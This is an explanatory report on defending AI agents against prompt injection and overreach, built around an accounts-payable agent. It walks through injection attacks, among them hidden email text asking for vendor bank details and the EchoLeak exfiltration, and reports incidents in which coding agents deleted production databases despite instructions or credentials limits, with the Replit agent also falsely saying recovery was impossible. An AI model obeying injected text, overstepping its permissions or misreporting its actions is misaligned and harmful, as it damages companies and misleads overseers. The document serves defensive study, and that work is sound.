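A gateway that checks each call separately can miss a dangerous combination, such as reading vendor records and then sending email. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and passing the labels on to everything the data influences.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. A secrecy label limits who may see the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it. Anything computed from several inputs inherits the strictest label of each kind:

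```
secrecy(result) = highest secrecy among the inputs
trust(result)   = lowest trust among the inputs
```

A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so it inherits the labels of everything the model has read.

Imagine that a developer gives the accounts-payable agent a `send_mail` tool so that it can answer vendors directly. An email arrives from outside the company, asking when an invoice will be paid. Hidden text in it tells the agent to reply with the full vendor list, including bank details and contract prices. The labels on the agent's context change as it works:

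| Step | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the company's instructions | Public | Trusted |
| It reads the email | Public | Untrusted |
| It looks up the vendor records | Secret | Untrusted |
| It requests `send_mail` to the outside address | Secret | Untrusted |

A rule blocks email to any outside address if the context is labeled both secret and untrusted, so the vendor list stays inside the company. The attacker can't get around the rule by rewording the text, because the labels depend on where the text came from, not on its content.

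The same rule blocks legitimate replies. To tell Harlow Paper that its money will arrive on Friday, the agent has to read Harlow's email and look up Harlow's record, so the context is again both secret and untrusted. A stricter rule, which FIDES can also enforce, prohibits any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context. This would stop every payment, because the agent's work always begins with an email from outside.

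Strict labels can block much of an agent's work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under FIDES's label policy, compared with 83.7% without it.

To slow the spread of labels, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name, so the text never enters the main context. When the model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number. An attacker could still make the number wrong, but a number can't contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues reported that FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its policies were on. With OpenAI's o1 model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent. Attacks still succeeded with the policies off, so hiding the text was not enough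 on its own.

Another remedy is endorsement, in which a trusted check raises the label on a particular value. The payment policy works much like this. An invoice is untrusted, but the gateway accepts its account number after finding the same number in the vendor database. The company can then act on an outsider's email without trusting the rest of it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL system separates the agent's plan from the data it reads. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had earlier proposed using two models to do this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he welcomed the system as a break from two and a half years of little progress.

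In CaMeL, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the accounts-payable agent, the program might be:

```
email   = read_mail(next invoice)
invoice = quarantined_model("find the order number and amount", email)
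order   = get_purchase_order(invoice.order_number)
vendor  = get_vendor(order.vendor)
submit_payment(vendor.name, invoice.amount, vendor.bank_account)
```

The privileged model never sees the email, so text hidden in it can't add a step that sends the vendor list to a stranger. But the text can still change values that the quarantined model extracts, so an attacker could alter the amount or name a different open order. If the program had taken the bank account from the invoice, the attacker could have changed that too.

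CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, developers write policies as Python functions, which the interpreter runs at each tool call. A policy might block any payment whose account number came from an email. The quality of the protection depends on those policies, as it does with an ordinary gateway.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. They also found that a system can be vulnerable even when each agent in it is protected. One agent may treat some text as untrusted data and then include it in a message to another agent, which treats the whole message as its user's instruction. Their remedy of sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels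 reduced attack success to 0.0%. It also reduced task completion, though by less with stronger models.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it prevents agents from completing many tasks. With its policies on, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) on AgentDojo's banking tasks, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). CaMeL with its policies off and that paper's own system each completed about twice as many. Some of the tasks require an agent to read an untrusted file and act on it, much as the accounts-payable agent does with an invoice. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reported that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks. CaMeL is also slow because it often calls a model again to revise its program. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.31 for an undefended agent.

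All three papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, so there was little incentive to tune CaMeL carefully, but their results point in the same direction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which aimed to adapt CaMeL for companies, still called it a promising prototype and said it needed formal proofs and a simpler programming language, among other things.

### Rules about where an action came from

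SEAgent and FORGE each record what has happened during a task as a graph, without changing how the agent works. Arrows in the graph connect agents, tools and the information passed between them. Before an action takes effect, the system checks whether a prohibited path leads to it.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built SEAgent, which uses permanent labels on tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels indicate, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the operation is and whether its results might contain untrusted text. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered external text to a sensitive tool that writes or executes something. Another defends against confused deputies by preventing an unverified agent from reaching a sensitive tool through a trusted agent. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any action that no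 rule prohibits, so it can miss harmful actions that its rules don't cover.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it wrongly blocked 5.13% of tasks that needed three or more tools and none that needed fewer. A single deployment may not achieve both results. The accounts-payable agent reads unfiltered external text and then calls a sensitive tool that writes data, so SEAgent's first rule would block every payment the agent tried to make. An administrator would have to add an exception that checked each payment's details.

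FORGE, the system built by Palumbo and colleagues, uses a logic language called Datalog, in which a rule can follow a chain of influence of any length. The rule against disclosure in the email example takes three lines in plain words:

```
an event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or depends on a tainted event
an event is secret if it is sensitive input, or depends on a secret event
block an outside email if it is both tainted and secret
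```

FORGE can also enforce more selective rules. For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy that checks whether the user requested an action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source, so an agent could still act after reading untrusted text. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks, almost twice as many as under the strict label policy. Attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% under the strict label policy and 14.1% with neither policy.

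Such checks can also help an agent finish its work. In simulated airline customer service, task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE enforced the airline's rules on refunds and cancellations. FORGE returned an explanation with each blocked call, so the agent could correct its mistake. This suggests that precise business rules may interfere less with an agent's work than broad rules about untrusted text.

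### Changing what passes through the gateway

Most of these checks either allow or block an action. Millstone and colleagues designed a gateway, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement, that can also change a request or its result. It can narrow a search, remove records from the answer or delete a sensitive field before it reaches the model. The data owner sets the maximum access, and the people who build an agent can only reduce it.

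If the accounts-payable agent requested Harlow Paper's record, such a gateway could return the contact details and leave out the contract prices. An injected instruction then could not make the agent leak the prices from its context. The company might also remove the bank account from the payment tool's arguments, so that the payment system always used the account on file.

Millstone and colleagues tested their design with four models on 71 tasks, using imitations of two business products, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer or a forbidden change took effect. The design cut failures from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. With one of the models, rules that could only block calls, narrow searches and remove whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials, while the full set of filters prevented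 them in every trial.

The agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests with the gateway, down from 79.1% without it. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy prohibited some of the requests. The share of trials in which an agent completed permitted work without a failure or a disclosure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. However, the researchers chose tasks that would test the policy. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

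### Comparing the results

The table lists the main results, with the undefended figure first where available. Progent's task completion figures are from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), and its running time is from *Agent-Sentry*.

| System | Tests | Attack success | Tasks completed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Several versions of AgentDojo | 12.9% to 0.2% | 31.0% or 37.5% with defence | 6.31 to 81.7 seconds |
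| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% | 4.26 seconds with defence |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks and time | 39.14% to 0% | From 8 points lower to 4 points higher, depending on the number of tools | From 18% faster to 7% slower |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | 14.1% to 0.9% | 83.7% to 62.5% | 5.93 to 7.70 seconds |
| Out-of-band enforcement | Imitations of Jira and ServiceNow | 57.6% to 0.2%, counting any failure | 79.1% to 60.9% | No extra model calls, delay not measured |

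Ranking the systems by these numbers would be a mistake. FORGE's undefended figure is lower than Progent's partly because the agent in FORGE's test already repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence. The out-of-band figure includes cases where protected data reached the model but went no further. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 19.6% of the papers it reviewed reported security, task completion, delay and model usage together, and warned against ranking systems tested on different tasks.

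The attack rates also come mostly from old models. Progent and FORGE both ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A company with a current model would start from a lower rate on these fixed attacks, so it would gain less from the defence but might lose as much useful work. Protection against attacks that a model was not trained to resist is therefore a stronger reason to use a gateway than the size of these reductions.

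For the accounts-payable agent, unfinished invoices would matter more than slower processing. If the agent had the same completion rates as the agents in FORGE's test, the policy would leave clerks about 420 more of the 2,000 monthly invoices. The extra running time would be about an hour a month. Even CaMeL's extra 75 seconds per task would add only 42 hours of computer time a month, and the company could process many invoices at once. But invoices are more uniform than AgentDojo's tasks, so a policy written for them should block fewer tasks.

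### Simpler rules for designing an agent

A company can also reduce the risk by limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three send them private data just by getting it to read some text. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack.

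EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, followed this route. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's documents. An outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot might later retrieve along with internal material when it answered a question. The instructions could then cause internal data to leave the company through the answer, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said it had not affected any customers.

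Copilot's context would have been labeled both secret and untrusted, and its answer could carry data out of the company. A rule restricting that flow could have stopped the disclosure. A gateway that checked only tool calls might have missed it, because the data left through the displayed answer. Progent excludes attacks on an agent's text output for the same reason, and the few attacks that still took effect in FORGE's AgentDojo test also concerned the final answer.

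The trifecta is a test for disclosure. It doesn't cover an agent that pays the wrong account without revealing anything. Meta's Rule of Two, which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his series of posts on the subject, covered in November 2025, is broader. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
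- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The accounts-payable agent has all three, since it reads outsiders' email, looks up bank details and makes payments. The company could split the work into two sessions. The first would read the email and produce only an order number and an amount. The second would look up the order and pay it without seeing the email. But the order number and amount would still come from an outsider, so the second session would need the gateway's checks.

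Splitting the work like this also makes the agent less flexible, because a vendor's explanation of an unusual invoice would not fit into an order number and an amount. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that openly accepts this trade-off. Its patterns reduce the risk of injection by preventing agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. This suits an agent that pays invoices better than one meant to handle any request.

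Both rules are appealing because a manager can apply them before anyone writes a policy, but they are crude. Two agents may have the same three properties even though one can pay only approved vendors and the other can pay anyone.

### Where the checks fail

A gateway enforces the policy someone wrote, which may differ from what the company wanted. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. In one test, an injected calendar event got through because the rule was weaker than the policy sentence it came from. In another, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The rules worked correctly, but the written policy did not prohibit this.

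Software can find some of these mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues note that a program can check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancies before anyone uses them. The program can't detect a requirement nobody wrote down. If the finance team forgot to limit payments to the unpaid amount on an order, the remaining rules would be consistent and would let the agent pay Harlow Paper £9,999 for a £4,180 order.

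Rules also depend on reliable information about the tools. To remove bank details from a vendor record, a gateway needs a description of which field contains them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared the structure of their results. For the others, a company would have to write and maintain the descriptions itself.

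The records the gateway consults can be wrong too. If a criminal phoned the accounts department and persuaded a clerk to change Harlow's bank details, the gateway would find the criminal's account on file, allow the next payment to it, and block any payment to Harlow's real account.

Some harmful actions satisfy every rule. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *NOMOS* recorded no successful attacks by the benchmark's measure, but injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from Progent's scope. For instance, an attacker who only wants the agent to favour one of several permitted products doesn't need it to make a prohibited call.

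Information can leak in a similar way. In four of Millstone and colleagues' trials, an agent disclosed a protected email address that it had never received but had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched repeatedly on a hidden field and used the number of matches to learn what the field contained. Each search was permitted, and the gateway removed the field from every result.

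Most of these tests also replay fixed attacks, which makes it harder to assess how the defences would handle attacks outside the benchmarks. Two studies included adaptive attackers, and the defences held up fairly well. When Shi and colleagues aimed three kinds of adaptive attack at the model that writes Progent's rules, attack success rose only slightly. Millstone and colleagues had another model attack the agent over up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. The attacking model caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the gateway and 0.9% with it, but it did not know the gateway's policy or look for weaknesses in the gateway's software.

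A determined attacker would probably look for a route that avoids the gateway. FORGE does not check data that an agent's code sends over unmonitored network connections. Progent's easiest installation method does not cover tools built into the agent. The gateway's rules can't block calls it never receives, so a company has to close those routes by other means.

The accounts-payable policy has a gap that requires no technical skill to exploit. Harlow Paper could invoice for an open order without delivering the paper. The vendor, account and amount would match, so the gateway would allow the payment. The company could add a rule that requires a delivery record, but then the check would depend on whoever signs for deliveries to record them accurately.

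## Isolation, human approval and reversible actions

A gateway will sometimes allow a payment it should have blocked, because a rule is missing or a record is wrong. The damage depends on what else the agent can reach and whether the company can still undo the payment. Many companies also rely on a person to approve risky actions, but people approve most of agents' requests, often without checking them.

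### Isolating the agent's software

An agent that can open files or run programs can access whatever its computer account can, plus anything its tools allow. On an employee's laptop, this might include saved passwords, unrelated documents and the company's internal network. Isolation puts the agent's software in a restricted environment, often called a sandbox. The operating system and the network enforce the sandbox's limits regardless of what the model writes.

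File isolation gives the environment only the folders that the task needs. The accounts-payable agent could be allowed to read the current invoice and write to a temporary folder, which the system deletes afterwards. Process isolation keeps the agent from inspecting or stopping other programs on the machine, and can limit its memory and running time. Engineers usually run the agent in either a container, which shares the host's operating system kernel, or a virtual machine, which runs its own. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly but uses more memory and takes longer to start. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises companies not to let isolated agents write to logs, so that an agent can't alter the record of what it did.

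Network isolation usually relies on an outbound allowlist, which names the destinations the environment may contact. A firewall or proxy refuses every other connection. The accounts-payable agent needs only the mail server, the purchasing system, the vendor database, the payment gateway and the model provider. If an attacker injected an instruction to upload the vendor list to an unlisted website, the connection would fail. The allowlist doesn't control what the agent does at permitted destinations, so the company still needs the gateway to check each action.

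Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox, which determines what it can do, with an approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in one specified area, but has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, which left 720 for a person or an automated system to review.

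Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks need access that the sandbox denies. This is less of a problem for the accounts-payable agent, which contacts the same few systems every day, than for a coding agent that often needs new software.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a service that holds passwords and keys and lets an agent use them without seeing them. When the accounts-payable agent submits a payment, the harness sends the request to the broker without a credential. The broker checks which agent and task the request belongs to, obtains a short-lived token, attaches it and forwards the request to the payment system. The agent receives only the result.

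Some brokers give the token to the harness instead. This keeps it out of the model's context, but the token may still be in memory or in a file that the agent's tools can read. Attaching the token at the broker is therefore safer.

A broker doesn't judge whether a payment is correct, and it can't recall tokens it has already issued, which OpenAI notes remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. A company using a broker also has to remove old credentials from the agent's environment, because the broker offers little protection if the same password is in a configuration file next to the agent.

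### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during an experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes to the project and told the agent not to proceed without approval. Evidently, no control outside the model enforced either instruction.

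The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, especially when the agent was wrong about the recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery tools, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation probably matters most, because an agent with no connection to the production database can't delete it, even if it misreads an instruction.

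A similar failure affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Railway hosted the database. According to its account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume, apparently as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

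The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after users deleted them on its website, but its API deleted them immediately. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

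PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaints that the API required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab, however, says that Railway also kept copies elsewhere for disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database and says the customer has all its data back. The OECD entry mentions significant data loss, but it may predate the recovery.

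Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. File isolation could have hidden the token from the agent, and a broker could have removed the need to store it on the machine. The delay would have helped even if both had failed, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do.

### Sorting actions by cost and reversibility

A company can't delay or review every action an agent takes, so it has to choose which ones to hold back. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It adds that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy would also misjudge whether deleting it requires approval.

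The classification can be too coarse or too fine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that broad categories block safe actions, while very detailed ones become a burden to maintain. For the accounts-payable agent, a short table may be enough:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Low | Yes, by deleting it | None beyond the role |
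| Read a vendor record | High if the data leaves the company | No, once an outsider has it | Narrow access and outbound limits |
| Schedule a payment of up to £10,000 | Moderate | Yes, until the money leaves | Delay and spending cap |
| Schedule a larger payment | High | Yes, until the money leaves | A person's approval |
| Send the money | Up to the whole payment run | Rarely | A separate system, which the agent can't control |

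Reading a record doesn't change the database, but it can be the hardest action to reverse. The same type of action can also belong in different rows. Deleting a file, for example, is permanent only if the system keeps no earlier versions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, therefore suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action.

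Software engineers have several ways to make an action easier to undo. A draft lets the agent prepare an action without carrying it out, and a delay leaves time to cancel. A backup can restore lost data if the agent's credentials can't delete the backup and someone has tested the restoration. When a system can't erase an action, a compensating transaction can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. A spending cap limits how much money the company could permanently lose, although it doesn't reverse any payments.

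### Making the payment step reversible

In the Harlow Paper example, `submit_payment` only schedules a payment, and the money leaves in the next payment run. If the company sends each payment at 4 p.m. on the working day after the agent schedules it, a clerk has until then to cancel it, while the money is still in the company's account. Many invoices allow 30 days for payment, so a one-day delay usually does little harm.

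The company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for five working days and call the vendor on the phone number it had before the bank details changed. This would address a weakness in the gateway, which relies on the vendor database even if a criminal has persuaded a clerk to alter it. The delay helps only if someone makes the call, since otherwise a fraudulent payment would still go through when the hold ends.

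Daily payment caps limit the damage when nobody notices a problem. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, or about 95 per working day. The gateway escalates any payment above £10,000, but 95 payments of £9,999 would total almost £950,000 without any escalation, if there were enough open orders. If the average invoice is £500, ordinary payments come to about £47,500 a day. A daily cap of £60,000 would leave some room for busy days and cut the worst case by more than 90%. A second cap of £10,000 per vendor per day would apply the escalation threshold to a large invoice that arrives in several parts.

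The payment system should enforce both caps itself and count every payment that uses the agent's identity. A count in the harness could reset when the harness restarts, and would miss payments made directly with a stolen token. When the agent reaches a cap, the remaining invoices should wait for a clerk.

Cancelling a payment requires a compensating transaction in the purchasing system. When the gateway allowed the £4,180 payment to Harlow, it subtracted that sum from the unpaid amount on order PO-7735. If a clerk cancels the payment, the compensating transaction has to add the £4,180 back to the unpaid amount, or the gateway will later block the correct payment as excessive.

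Once a mistaken payment has gone out, the remedy depends on who received it. If the agent paid Harlow twice, Harlow can refund the duplicate or credit it against the next invoice. If the money went to a criminal, an accountant can correct the company's books, but the bank may not be able to recover the funds. Delays and caps are therefore more valuable for payments than any procedure for reversing them.

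### How often people approve without checking

A company could instead require a person to approve every payment. The best evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, whose developers can record how users respond to each approval request.

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

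The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated alternative to these prompts. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found less extreme results. When prompted about actions that exceeded what the agent should have done, participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40.3%, those in a group with an automatic mode approved 46.1%, and those who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8%. The policy group saw only the actions that their rules had referred to them, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing a policy makes people less careful.

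Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, often because it showed a command but not its effect on files. Some reports involved both problems.

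New users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. The increase may reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A developer who treats every approval as a sign of trust could therefore widen an agent's permissions when users are approving actions out of fatigue.

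All of this evidence concerns software work. A clerk checking an amount and a familiar vendor may do better than a programmer checking a long command, but it would be unwise to assume that the clerk would stop most bad payments. In the earlier estimate, prompt injection cost the company an average of £400 a month, at £20,000 per successful attack. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of bad payments would reduce the average to about £346. A cap of £10,000 on each loss would reduce it to £200, even if the reviewer caught nothing.

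### The reviewing load

Suppose that a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each:

```
every action:   2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours
5% escalated:     100 × 30 seconds =  3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes
```

Reviewing every request would take more than two full-time employees, who would have to stay alert through hundreds of nearly identical ones. If 5% were escalated, one person could review them in under an hour.

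At the same speed, reviewing the accounts-payable agent's 95 daily payments would take about 48 minutes. The company could spare that time, but the clerk would see most of the payments after approving dozens of others, as Anthropic's testers did when they caught only 5%. If the gateway escalated one payment in twenty, the clerk would have about five a day and could spend almost ten minutes on each, long enough to open the invoice, check the order and call the vendor. The other 90 payments would go out unreviewed, which is tolerable only because the delay and the caps still apply.

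Developers have started to use a second model as the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, this automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. The check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

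OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox in its snapshot and denied seven. Only three of those denials led the agent to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but they warn that testers had misled it into approving commands and that it can't guarantee security. An automated reviewer could help choose which payments a clerk sees, but it shouldn't replace the caps.

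Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6% figure casts some doubt on this advice, although the testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Someone who reviews five unusual payments a day has a different task and may well do it better, but the published experiments don't show how much better.

### What the reviewer needs to see

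*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, cover one exact action, show its combined consequences and make claims that the reviewer can check. A request that asks only whether to allow `submit_payment` meets none of these conditions. For an escalated invoice from Harlow Paper, the clerk might instead see this:

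```
Task          Pay invoices that match an open order
Payment       £12,600.00 to Harlow Paper for invoice HP-2304
Account       Ending 3351, changed 3 December
              Earlier payments went to the account ending 0417
Order         PO-7802, £12,600.00 unpaid, no delivery recorded
Total         Third payment to Harlow this week, £21,300.00 in all
Can I undo?   Yes, until 4 p.m. on 8 December
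```

The changed account and the missing delivery are the two facts most likely to make a clerk stop. Both come from company records, with links to the originals. If the agent wrote the summary, an injected instruction could make it leave them out.

The approval should apply only to this payment. If the agent changes the amount or the account after approval, the payment system should discard the approval and require a new one. Following the principle of separation of privilege, the approver should be someone other than the person who requested the payment or changed the bank details.

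Refusals need as much care as approvals. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the intended limit. So if a clerk rejects Harlow's payment, the payment system should block further payments on that invoice until a person reopens it.

People may also judge a whole plan better than its separate steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans for poor quality rather than for safety, but the rejections show that they were reading. The accounts-payable agent could present each day's payments as one list, with unusual entries at the top. A single button to approve the whole list would again let people approve payments without reading them, so each unusual entry should need a separate decision.

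### Low-risk tasks or wider autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would stop the accounts-payable agent from making payments, and perhaps from accessing bank details. The agent could still read invoices and draft replies.

The same guidance also recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. The conclusion partly resolves the conflict by advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. It gives no test for deciding when those practices and standards have matured.

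OpenAI suggests giving an agent a clearly defined purpose at first and expanding its capabilities as evidence accumulates that its limits work. Before each expansion, the security team should confirm that someone has approved the additional authority and that monitoring and recovery can support it. OpenAI also argues that controls which obstruct legitimate work push employees towards less governed tools. The number of Claude Code users who turn off permission checks gives this some support.

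Anthropic has gone further, describing a "deployment overhang" in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder, it cited estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. Those estimates measure capability, but an agent that succeeds half the time is useful only for work like writing software that someone will test, not for sending money. Both companies also sell agents, so they benefit when customers give agents more work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can use a very capable model and still require approval for its actions.

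The agencies' advice is sound where an action is irreversible and the only safeguard is a person clicking "approve". It is too strict if it treats risk as a fixed property of the task. A £400 payment to a long-standing vendor may be less risky than an email containing customer records if the company can cancel the payment within a day. A task that looks harmless can also have serious effects. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* counts other agents' actions as part of an agent's effective autonomy if the agent can influence them. By this measure, a sub-agent that only matches invoices to orders is not low-risk if another agent makes payments based on its matches.

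The accounts-payable agent could therefore gain autonomy in three stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What a clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments | Releases every payment |
| 2 | Schedule payments of up to £500 to vendors the company has paid before | Releases all others |
| 3 | Schedule any payment that the gateway and the caps allow | Reviews escalated payments |

The company should also be ready to move the agent back a stage after a failure, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Deciding when to move it forward is harder. If clerks checked all 2,000 payments in the first month and found no errors, the company could be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below 0.15%, because at that rate the chance of a month without errors would be 0.9985^2,000, or about 5%. But a rate just below that would still mean about three wrong payments a month.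 The calculation also assumes that the clerks notice every error, which the approval studies give little reason to expect.

A month without errors is even weaker evidence that the agent will resist attacks. If one invoice in 1,000 contains an injected instruction, the agent will have seen about two that month. An agent that follows half of these instructions would have a 25% chance of resisting both. An attacker could also wait until the company had raised the agent's limits. The company should therefore set the caps at each stage by how much it can afford to lose, even if the agent has never made a bad payment.

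## Security checks in building and changing agents

An accounts-payable agent that a company tested in March may behave differently in June, even if the company hasn't changed its code. The provider may have updated the model, or the operator of an MCP server may have rewritten a tool. The company chose the agent's permissions and payment caps for the version it tested, so it needs to check the agent before release and again whenever something important changes.

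DevSecOps teams already do much of this for ordinary software. Automated checks look for known vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, tests run on every change, and a few users get a new version before everyone else. But this process assumes that software that passes a test once will pass it again, and that its behaviour changes only when somebody changes the code.

Neither assumption holds for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, because of randomness in the model or differences in its context and surroundings. If the agent mishandles a certain invoice in 2% of runs, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the problem. The company would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

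An agent's behaviour can also change even if the company's code doesn't. For example, Anthropic handed some Claude Opus 5 requests to an older model, which seems to have made the product easier to attack. The operator of an MCP server can also rewrite a tool's description after the company has approved it.

### From proposal to release

A release process for agents keeps the usual DevSecOps steps and adds a few:

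| Step | What goes in | What blocks release | What teams often miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Owner, purpose, systems, data and permitted actions | No named owner | Agents and MCP servers that developers installed themselves |
| Threat model | Untrusted inputs, the harm each could cause and the control that would stop it | A serious harm that only the model's judgement prevents | Permissions that are dangerous together |
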